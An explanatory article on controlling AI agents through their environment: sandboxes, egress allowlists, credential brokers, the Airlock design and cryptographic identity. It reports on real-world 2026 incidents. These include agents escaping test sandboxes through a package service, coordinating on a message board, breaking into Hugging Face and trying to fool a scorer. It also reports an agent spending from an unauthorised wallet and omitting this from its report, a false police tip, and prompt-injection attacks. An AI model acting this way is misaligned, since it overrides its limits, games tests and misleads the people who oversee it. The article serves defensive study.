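# Ecosystem-level controls for AI agents: isolation from payment systems and the live web, and verifiable digital identity

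## What it means to control an agent through its environment

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment interface. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers its user, an agent also sends emails, fills in forms and spends money, and most of this happens on computers that belong to someone else. Developers try to make agents safe largely by training the AI model and giving it written instructions. Ecosystem-level controls are instead placed in the agent's environment: the network, the browser, the website, the payment system or a registry. Two of the main kinds are isolation, which limits what an agent can reach or spend, and verifiable identity, which lets others establish which agent acted, on whose authority, and who is responsible for it. The subject became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed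 cases in which their models had acted on outside systems in ways the companies had not intended.

### How an agent acts

The language model at the centre of an agent produces text and nothing else. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, other software has to carry out every action. The process is a loop:

1. The software around the model sends it the user's request, along with a list of tools and the form of input each one takes.
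2. The model replies with a structured request, which names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The software runs the operation, and whatever lies at the other end (a database, a website, a bank) responds.
4. The software adds that response to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model asks for another tool or gives a final answer, which ends the loop.

The model receives a tool's description and results, but never its code. For most tools, the company that built the application runs that code. For a few, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run it, and they may run several searches before returning anything to the application. In both cases the model only requests an action, and whoever runs the code can refuse to carry it out.

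Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight from Boston to Chicago next Friday for under $300. The model's first request might be a fare search, its tenth a card payment. Along the way the task touches all of these systems:

| System | Who runs it | What it does in the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The agent's provider | Takes the instruction and shows the result |
| Model servers | The model's developer | Produce each tool request |
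| Agent software | The provider, or the traveller | Runs the requests and returns the results |
| Browser or sandbox | The provider, a cloud company or the traveller | Loads pages and runs code |
| Network and address lookup | Internet companies | Carry requests to outside addresses |
| Fare-comparison site | A travel company | Lists flights and prices |
| Airline site and reservation system | The airline | Holds the seat and issues the ticket |
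| Email account | An email company | Receives the confirmation, sometimes a login code |
| Stored card or digital wallet | A bank or wallet company | Supplies the payment details |
| Payment processor and card network | Payment companies | Carry the charge to the traveller's bank |
| Card-issuing bank | The bank | Approves or declines the charge |

The model's developer may control only one or two of these rows, and other parties could install checks at the rest.

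Nobody can list in advance which rows the agent will visit, or in what order. Under the definition in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running, so two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that with older automation, such as a trading bot or an ad-buying platform, an observer could mostly list the permissible actions and failure modes at design time. They argue that with agents, accountability no longer rests on a single click or moment of authorisation. The traveller clicked once, to send the message, and the agent's loop determined everything after that, including the choice of airline and the moment of payment.

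### Changing the model, or changing what surrounds it

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction most clearly. It defines a system-level intervention as anything that alters the AI system itself, such as fine-tuning, prompting or filtering the training data. Agent infrastructure consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with its surroundings and what effects it has on them. The paper draws a comparison with road safety, where driver training is a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure.

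The comparison can be extended a little. A roundabout slows good and bad drivers alike, which is roughly what isolation does to agents. A speed camera works because a number plate can be traced to an owner who can be fined, not because it physically slows anyone, and identity controls follow the same logic. The comparison fails on ownership. A public authority can put a roundabout where it likes, whereas the systems in the flight booking belong to a dozen companies, each with its own reasons to install a control or leave it out.

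Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another party. It would let the airline learn which agent instance made the booking and for whom. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history, memory and tools. Two travellers using the same product have separate instances, and one may deserve trust that the other does not. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with everyone else, for instance through a booking interface reserved for agents or a step at which a human must approve the payment. Response infrastructure detects harmful actions and repairs them, as when the airline voids a mistaken ticket.

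Verifiable identity falls under attribution, and isolation mostly under interaction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* covers little of isolation, listing separate channels for agent traffic but not sandboxes or spending caps. Chan's essay *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* includes both among the tools that help users control their own agents.

A spending cap illustrates the difference between the two approaches. If the traveller types "stay under $300", the cap is part of the prompt and holds only as long as the model follows it. If the bank declines any charge above $300, the cap is an ecosystem-level control and holds whatever the model does. A cap stored as a software setting that the agent can change falls between the two, but it is closer to an instruction because it holds only as long as the agent leaves it alone. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI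 Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports on tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which, under certain conditions, nine of ten frontier models bypassed policies that users had set and lifted the spending caps.

Training better models is not enough, partly because the airline cannot do it. The airline receives requests from agents trained by many different developers and cannot inspect any of them. A control on the airline's side works on an agent "regardless of its internal logic", according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using agents. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training methods and content filters cannot, by their structure, ensure that every action passes through a check, because they shape what a model writes, while other software carries out the actions. This seems right as a claim about guarantees, since training can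 make an unwanted purchase rare but leaves the route to the purchase open. That does not make training less important, because a bank that enforces the $300 limit perfectly will still approve $280 for a flight on the wrong Friday.

Papers also disagree about where in the loop a check should go. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes putting it just before an agent causes an irreversible side effect and leaving the planning alone. For the flight, that means letting the agent search as it pleases and stopping it at the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. This reduces the amount of checking, and the airline and the bank don't have to understand the agent's reasoning. But as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out, the meaning of a step depends on the steps before it. Sending an email is harmless in itself but may be a serious leak if the agent opened a confidential file two steps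 earlier. A check that covers only the last step will miss that, so somebody has to give it information about the earlier ones.

### Four sources of harm

Agents can do damage for quite different reasons, and a control that deals with one of them may be useless against another.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police web page, writing that it might have seen someone near the scene. It was running an automated test that asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The case can be classed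 as a mistake by the agent because no attacker was involved and the agent broke no explicit rule about forms. That classification is open to doubt because, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of the incidents in the same disclosure as "persistence", a different failing in which the model works around a restriction when it should stop.

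The user can be malicious, in which case the agent harms other people by doing what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants. Chan and colleagues mention phone scams that voice agents can carry out, and a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming synthetic music from many fake accounts. They offer the Spotify fraud as a parallel, not as the work of an AI agent, but agents could exploit the same weakness, since the service counted each account as a separate listener.

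A third party can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction. This works because the agent's loop puts the user's request and the contents of a web page into the same conversation, where the model can mistake one for the other. In the indirect form of the attack, the planted text sits in a page, document or record that the agent retrieves. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found real websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. On the fare-comparison site, a few lines of such text could target every agent that came looking for a flight. Similarly, Chan argues that if many businesses used one company's agent to manage their stock, a single injection on a supplier's website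 could sabotage or hijack all of those agents.

Finally, an agent can knowingly exceed its task. On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum payment network. When it couldn't get free test tokens, it paid from a funded wallet it was not authorised to use, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens had little real-world value, but the case is worth attention because of the evidence about the model's reasoning. Schenck (2026) writes in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* that the model weighed the ethics of the step before taking it, and Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that it left the spending out of its report. "Knowingly"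 here means that the model's own reasoning included considerations against the act but it acted anyway, which need not imply anything about an inner life.

Isolation guards against mistakes, hijacked agents and agents that exceed their task because it limits what an agent can do, regardless of why it tries. A browser that could not submit forms would have kept the false tip from reaching the police. An agent with a $300 cap and a fixed list of payees cannot send $2,000 to a stranger, even if it follows instructions on a web page to do so. Isolation is much weaker against a malicious user, because the user often chooses the machine, the software and the limits.

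This kind of control also leaves a gap against hijacking. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. A €0.02 transfer with planted text in its description field could make the bank's assistant deliver a convincing phishing message. (Their company, Blue41, sells protection for AI agents, and this was a proof of concept, not an attack on a real customer.) The assistant did not have to contact any forbidden address. The phishing message would reach the customer in the assistant's answer, and blocking its answers would make the assistant useless.

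Identity is the main defence against the malicious user. Anonymous fraud is easy, and it becomes riskier once a service can link many accounts to one person, or an agent's phone calls to whoever controls the agent. In the other three cases, identity helps mostly after the event. Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. With a reliable label on the submission, they could have known in July that a machine had sent it, and whose machine it was. Identity can even mislead before the event. A hijacked agent is still the traveller's genuine agent, logged in to the traveller's account, so an airline that checks only who is calling will let it proceed.

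### Keys, signatures and credentials

Proving identity to a stranger over a network depends on public-key cryptography. A key pair consists of two related numbers or sets of numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. If the keys are long enough, computing the private key from the public one is infeasible.

A digital signature uses a public and private key pair to show that the holder of the private key approved a particular message. The signer's software first computes a short number from the message, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, but nobody can create a new valid one without the private key.

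RSA, one of the older signature schemes, is simple enough to do by hand with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the fingerprint of "book the flight, at most $300" is 4. To sign, the traveller's software raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the airline raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint. If someone had changed $300 to $900, the fingerprint would be some other number, say 5, and the check would fail. Real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, the product of two secret primes, and the scheme's security depends on how hard it is to recover those primes.

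The check proves that the holder of a certain key signed a certain message, but not who the holder is. To establish that, someone the airline already trusts must sign a statement, called a certificate, that the public key belongs to a particular person, company or agent. Web browsers rely on certificates whenever they open a secure page. The browser comes with the public keys of certain certifying bodies and uses them to check that the site controls the airline's web address. Official identity documents could work the same way, and Chan notes that governments would then have to provide a way to verify them, such as a public key.

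A credential is any data that proves an identity or a permission, such as a password, a private key or a signed certificate. A password has to be shown to be used, so the site that receives it, or an agent that types it in, could reuse it elsewhere. A private key can stay on one device, which sends out only signatures. Somebody could still copy a signed message and resend it, so well-designed messages include a time or a single-use number. Credentials also differ in how much they allow. The traveller's card number permits any purchase up to the card's limit, while a scoped token could permit one payment of at most $300 to one airline before midnight.

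The Sepolia incident shows that these mechanisms do not establish whether an agent had permission to act. Anyone who holds a cryptocurrency wallet's private key can control the wallet, and the payment network accepts any transfer with a valid signature. It cannot check whether the signer had permission. To cover permission, the traveller could sign a statement that names the agent's public key and lists what the agent may buy. The airline could then check the traveller's signature on that statement and the agent's signature on the order.

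## How an agent is isolated from machines and networks

Whoever holds a wallet's private key can spend from it, so a sensible precaution is to keep the key out of the agent's reach. The same precaution applies to files, machines and websites that the agent's task does not need. Engineers do this by running the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact.

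### What counts as a sandbox

The term "sandbox" comes from computer security. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *Sandbox*, defines it as a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use. Instructing an agent not to leave a folder does not meet this definition, because the environment itself must enforce the limit and block even the resources nobody thought to list.

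Researchers who evaluate AI systems use the word for something larger. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define an AI sandbox as a "controlled and instrumented environment" for testing AI systems while limiting the harm they can do. It must include ways to isolate the system, watch it, step in and preserve a record of what happened. They write it as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). If a company tested the flight-booking agent before release, the eight parts might be:

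| Symbol | Part | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The flight agent |
| E | Model of the environment | Copies of the fare-comparison and airline sites |
| B | Boundary | The machine and network rules that keep the agent away from real airlines |
| C | Inputs the testers can vary | Fares, sold-out flights, planted text |
| M | Monitoring | A log of every tool request |
| I | Intervention | A switch that stops the run |
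| A | Evidence kept afterwards | Logs, software versions, settings |
| R | Residual risk | Whatever might still cross B, and conditions nobody tested |

Only B is a sandbox in NIST's sense. The other parts turn it into an experiment whose results somebody else can interpret.

A testbed is equipment set up for repeatable experiments, and it may have an open connection to the internet. A simulation imitates the world in which the agent acts, but if the simulator runs on a connected computer, the agent's code could still contact real machines. A regulatory sandbox, such as those provided for in the EU's AI Act, is a legal arrangement in which an authority supervises a limited trial through approvals and reports. It doesn't block connections, so an agent in one could be booking real flights for real customers.

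Singh and colleagues also offer a rule for how much a sandbox test can prove. For a claim D, a reviewer grades the evidence e(d) on each dimension d that the claim depends on as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. Support for the claim can be no better than the lowest grade: L(D) = min e(d). They apply this to the claim that an agent is safe with real accounts because it does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments built from self-hosted websites and simulated tools. The logs and the repeatability of the test may be Strong, but if nothing shows that permission checks would contain an agent with real authority, support for the claim is Absent, even after ten thousand more successful runs.

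### Layers between the agent and the machine

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries around a sandbox. The host boundary protects the files and software of the computer on which the sandbox runs. The network boundary keeps data in the sandbox from leaking out and protects outsiders from the agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar division and adds a category for which tools the model may call.

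The boundary with the host depends mostly on the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, and other programs ask it for access through requests known as system calls. Isolation methods differ in how much of the host's own kernel the agent's code can address. The usual ranking, from weakest to strongest, is:

| Layer | What the agent's code shares with the host | What has to be sound |
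|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | The kernel and the rules |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel and the software that sets up containers |
| User-space kernel | The kernel, but only indirectly and through a few calls | The substitute kernel and those few calls |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, through a hypervisor | The hypervisor and its imitation devices |
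| Hardware-protected virtual machine | The processor, and the host's control of scheduling | The chip and its firmware, plus the hypervisor for the host's own safety |

A restricted process is an ordinary program that runs under extra rules from the operating system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, applies these rules with tools such as Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. It may write only inside its working folder, and Anthropic notes that the rules also apply to any other program the agent starts. Restricted processes start quickly. *Sandlock* (2026), a design of this type, aims to start in under 10 milliseconds and argues that a container is excessive for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. But the agent's code still makes calls directly to the host's kernel, and a kernel bug could let it bypass the rules.

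A container gives code its own view of files, processes and the network, but it still uses the host's kernel. Flaws in the kernel or in the software that runs containers can break this isolation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used program for running containers. The flaw, since repaired, let a specially made container reach the host's files. The paper also describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited container weaknesses that the testers had planted, so the agent itself is a possible attacker.

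A user-space kernel is a substitute kernel that runs between the code and the host. The best-known example is gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code on claude.ai. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the substitute handles every system call itself and passes none directly to the host. It can make only a small set of host calls, which by default excludes creating new network sockets. To attack the host, an attacker would first have to compromise the substitute, and would then be limited to those calls. Some programs run more slowly under gVisor, and unusual kernel features may be missing.

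In a virtual machine, the agent's code has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides up the real hardware and gives each virtual machine imitation devices, such as disks. Firecracker, a stripped-down design, can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory, according to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment. That makes it practical to give every job its own virtual machine. However, virtual machines do not always provide stronger isolation, because the code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call, as gVisor's developers point out, and a bug in it is just as dangerous.

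All of these methods leave the host in full control. A confidential virtual machine limits that control because the processor blocks even the host's operating system and hypervisor from accessing the machine's memory. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software the machine started with. These protections mainly guard the guest from the host, which is the opposite of what a sandbox is for. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that putting an agent and its supervising software in the same confidential machine shields both from the host but leaves the supervisor exposed to the agent.

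The ranking is based on how the layers are built, and little comparative testing supports it. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of the software layer that carries out agents' actions. The five on isolation each reported results against attackers their own authors had specified, and none tested both its design and an access-control system on the same benchmark. Only one of the 39 papers dealt mainly with network egress.

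### Controlling what leaves the sandbox

Egress control limits which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. The rules normally block every address by default, because lists of forbidden items have a poor record. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Those lists covered commands, not web addresses, but a list of banned sites has the same weakness because whoever writes it must anticipate every site that should be blocked.

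An allowlist then names the exceptions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It lets an agent reach three destinations: the service that looks up addresses, a gateway to its tools, and one model provider. Sandboxes that only run code typically get no outside access. The list has to identify destinations by name because their numeric addresses change. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes revocable permissions that also specify the type of data and the purpose. For the flight agent, one might read "passport number, to the airline, to issue the ticket". The paper leaves open how detailed such permissions should be. Purpose looks especially hard to enforce, because the passport number travels over the same connection whatever it is for.

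A proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf, usually enforces the limits on network access. This works only if the agent has no other route to the network. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that some programs ignore the settings that direct them to a proxy, so it is safer to remove any other route than to rely on those settings. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a virtual machine with no network card. Its only link to the outside is a channel to a program on the host, which looks up each site's address, refuses internal ones and connects to the exact address it checked. A request for a site that is not on the approved list waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. A separate program that the agent cannot reach signs a record of each decision. The first version passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but these were the developer's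 own tests.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the name of the site and little else. To check the contents, the proxy must decrypt each message and encrypt it again, and the software in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the site's. Everything the agent sends is then readable at the proxy, which makes the proxy a valuable target for attackers.

### Keeping secrets outside

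An agent that can read a password can also send it somewhere. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a controlled exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Defences in the model had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing message and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

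A credential broker goes further and keeps secrets out of the sandbox. The agent gets a placeholder, and the broker, which runs outside the sandbox, replaces it with the real secret in approved requests. Ghosh's system replaces the placeholder only in one designated field and only for named sites. The proxy blocks the placeholder if it appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, and it deletes the real secret from replies. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks a broker above a locked-down network as a defence against tools that bypass the official gateway, because such a tool would have no secret to use.

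In the healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, an attacker who took over an agent could use the proxy but would not get the keys behind it. The attacker could still request anything the proxy approves, so the proxy also limits the destination, size and frequency of requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) would narrow this access further by permitting the agent to take a specific action instead of letting it use a key generally. For instance, a flight agent might be able to trigger one payment to one airline, but not sign any other message with the same key. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it, so it's too early to say how well this works.

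### One booking request, step by step

Suppose the flight agent runs its code in a virtual machine with no network card and has settled on a $280 fare. With a proxy and a broker in place, the booking could go like this:

1. The model writes a structured request to submit the airline's booking form, with a placeholder where the traveller's login should be.
2. The agent software runs the request inside the virtual machine. With no network device available, the connection goes through the single channel to the proxy on the host.
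3. The proxy finds the airline's name on the allowlist, looks up its numeric address and checks that the address is not an internal one.
4. The broker confirms that this login belongs with this airline and swaps the placeholder for the real one.
5. The proxy sends the form over an encrypted connection and records the destination and which login it used.
6. When the airline replies, the proxy removes any copy of the login and passes the page back to the virtual machine. The agent software adds it to the conversation.

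If planted text on the fare-comparison site had told the agent to send the login to a stranger's website, step 3 would have stopped the connection, and the message would have contained only a placeholder for the login anyway. If the text had told the agent to choose a worse flight on the same airline, every step would have succeeded.

### Airlock: a separate machine for the checks

These controls all depend on the agent being unable to tamper with the program that does the checking, but in practice it often can. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, a popular assistant that runs on the user's own machine. In all four, the code that enforced file permissions ran with the same privileges as the code that handled outside input. An attacker who took over the input-handling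 code could therefore interfere with the enforcement of file permissions.

Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft presented in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to separate an agent from the controls on it. It came after reports that agents had escaped their sandboxes during training. The design gives each agent a pair of confidential virtual machines. One runs the agent and its tools, and the other, the Airlock machine, holds the policies, credentials and logs. The agent's machine can exchange data with the outside only through a file system and a socket (a channel for messages), both of which the Airlock machine provides. Firmware on the processor lets the agent's machine share memory only with the Airlock machine, so an agent that took over its whole operating system would still have only those two channels.

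When the agent opens a web connection, the request passes to the Airlock machine, which checks it against the user's policy and makes the real connection itself. It also replaces fake credentials with real ones. File requests go through a similar check. Each new encrypted web connection waits until it is recorded in a Microsoft-run external ledger whose entries nobody can alter or remove. If an attacker later took over the Airlock machine too, the earlier records would survive, apart from file accesses and some minor network events in the last few seconds. An outside party, such as an airline, could verify those records and the machine's attestation to confirm that a booking came from an agent confined under a known policy.

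Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with an ordinary arrangement in which everything runs in a single confidential machine:

| Measurement | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Most file operations | At most 14% overhead |
| Small writes forced to disk one at a time | 2.5 times the delay, 35% lower throughput |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 118% slower |
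| Bulk data throughput between agent and supervisor | 51–70% lower |
| Average time for a whole task | 91.4 seconds, up from 85.7 (7%) |
| The same with the outside ledger | 95.0 seconds |

Even with the loss of throughput, the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits per second, faster than the 2.5 that the test board's network port carries. Whole tasks slowed only a little because the agent spent more than 70% of its time waiting for the model. The 7% figure is rough because it comes from only 12 tasks with six runs each, and the agent didn't always take the same number of steps. The disk-heavy tasks finished slightly faster with Airlock. No commercial chip with the required Arm technology existed at the time, so the researchers used a small development board that imitated it in software. They expect real hardware to perform better.

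The design still depends on the chip and its firmware working as specified and on the user writing a sensible policy. The Airlock machine must also handle hostile input correctly, even though it contains a full operating system kernel and thousands of lines of new code. The design makes hidden signals between the agent and a cooperating host harder to send, but not impossible. The guarantees don't cover physical attacks or attempts to overload the system. They also don't cover misuse of remote services that the policy allows, which may be the largest gap for most users.

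### Is an agent with one permitted service isolated?

Even a sandbox that allows contact with a single outside service can leak data if an attacker has an account on that service. Anthropic used a similar setup for Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work that runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The allowlist included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could cause Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The proxy had checked that the address was permitted, but that check did not establish that the recipient was permitted too.

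Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as "a capability grant", meaning that it allows every function available at that address. The company fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, thereby checking whose account is in use. But that check works for only one service, and every other entry on a list may need its own.

How isolated an agent is depends on what its permitted services can do. A model provider that only returned text would leave the agent nearly isolated. A file-storage service connects it to every other account holder, and an email service connects it to anyone with an email address. Some services also fetch things from elsewhere on request. Ghosh gives the example of a public server for software packages, which could pass data on to places that aren't on the allowlist. It therefore makes more sense to ask what an agent can do through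 its permitted routes, and to whom, than whether it is isolated.

An agent with very limited network access can still learn about its surroundings. AISI ran an OpenClaw agent whose only external network access was through internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out what it could. The agent identified the organisation, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research. Some of the clues were in network settings and certificates inside the sandbox, so people building a sandbox also have to decide what information it contains.

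An agent can also use permitted routes to take actions that nobody asked for. Rashidi describes an experiment in which researchers removed the sentence stating what Claude Code was authorised to do. The rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, and the agent had permission for every one of them.

### Usefulness and the number of routes

An agent in a sandbox with no outside connections could not book a flight, but each connection that makes the agent more useful also gives data another way to leave. The list of allowed connections can grow quickly. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests programming agents behind a proxy that allows 205 domains, a list adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code. The paper calls this setting hardened, and it is more restrictive than open internet access. But if each domain exposes all the functions behind it, there are far more than 205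 things to review. The list also adds no sites for particular tasks, so the proxy will refuse a request to any other domain a task needs.

People can approve exceptions as they come up, but they do it badly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Restricting the process and letting it run freely within its limits cut the requests by 84%, which is a good argument for setting firm limits instead of constantly asking for permission. Inconvenience can also lead people to run agents without these limits. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used programming agents ran them in a sandbox. That figure is only a rough indication because he recruited respondents largely through his own professional and university networks.

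For many tasks, a better compromise is to divide the work between sandboxes. *Sandlock* supports this by letting each stage of a job run under different limits, enforced by the kernel. A flight agent could search the open web from a sandbox that contains no passport number or login, then book from a second one that holds the traveller's details but can contact only the chosen airline. Only short data in a fixed format, such as a flight number, a date and a price, should pass between them, because free text could carry planted instructions into the second sandbox.

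## What the 2026 containment failures show

AI companies depend on sandboxes most when they test how well a model can break into computer systems. To measure the model's full ability, they switch off safeguards that are in the versions customers use, so the sandbox has to provide the protection those safeguards would have provided. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models in such tests had broken into real organisations' systems.

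The tests had seemed safe because a sandboxed agent supposedly cannot harm outsiders. That argument has four premises:

1. Every route from the sandbox to the outside is closed.
2. The services that the agent can reach from inside cannot become routes.
3. The sandbox is running with the configuration its designers intended.
4. If the agent gets out anyway, somebody notices in time to stop it.

If premises 1 to 3 were certain, nobody would need premise 4. They never are, so noticing a breach early is the backstop.

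### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but the agent could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally so that sandboxes would not have to contact public package sites.

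According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 9 an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, but the outbound network controls blocked it. However, the package service had its own internet connection for downloading packages, and agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to send other requests over that connection.

The agents also communicated through the service, which they all used. Some left notes there, and others found them and replied. The first of these message boards appeared in May and didn't depend on any flaw, since the agents were using access that OpenAI had given them for installing software. Anthropic's allowlist for Claude Cowork had the same weakness, because allowing a service meant allowing everything it could do.

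On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained administrator access to parts of the platform's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

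The best evidence on the scale of the attack comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used the message board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

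Any agent in this incident could use what another had discovered, whereas sandbox designers usually think about what one agent can do. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents also influenced each other's judgement. One paused because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others read the board and refused to take part.

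These figures have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the seven questions it and METR agreed on did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board itself, but claims about what the agents were trying to achieve are less certain.

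### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 tasks out of the 898 in the test. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model has solved may still be possible, but METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks whose named flaw could not be exploited at all. ExploitGym's developers included such tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

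Many of the agents already had their flags because they had worked out how the test generated them, and those flags would have been enough for a passing score. But they had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says looking up solutions online was a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. METR's account fits better with how many agents kept going after they already had a flag. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass their test. A sandbox designer who considered only agents with some reason to attack Hugging Face would have missed this risk.

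### Fifty-four days of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents first used the package service to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity around that time, but incident-response leaders did not learn how significant it was |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
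| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashed the package service | OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None from OpenAI; Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |

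The July 19 alert came 54 days after agents first reached the internet and eight days after they first ran code at Hugging Face. By then the agents were also attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that attack set off the alert. OpenAI connected it to the activity at Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI might have taken longer to discover that activity if the agents had not attacked its own systems.

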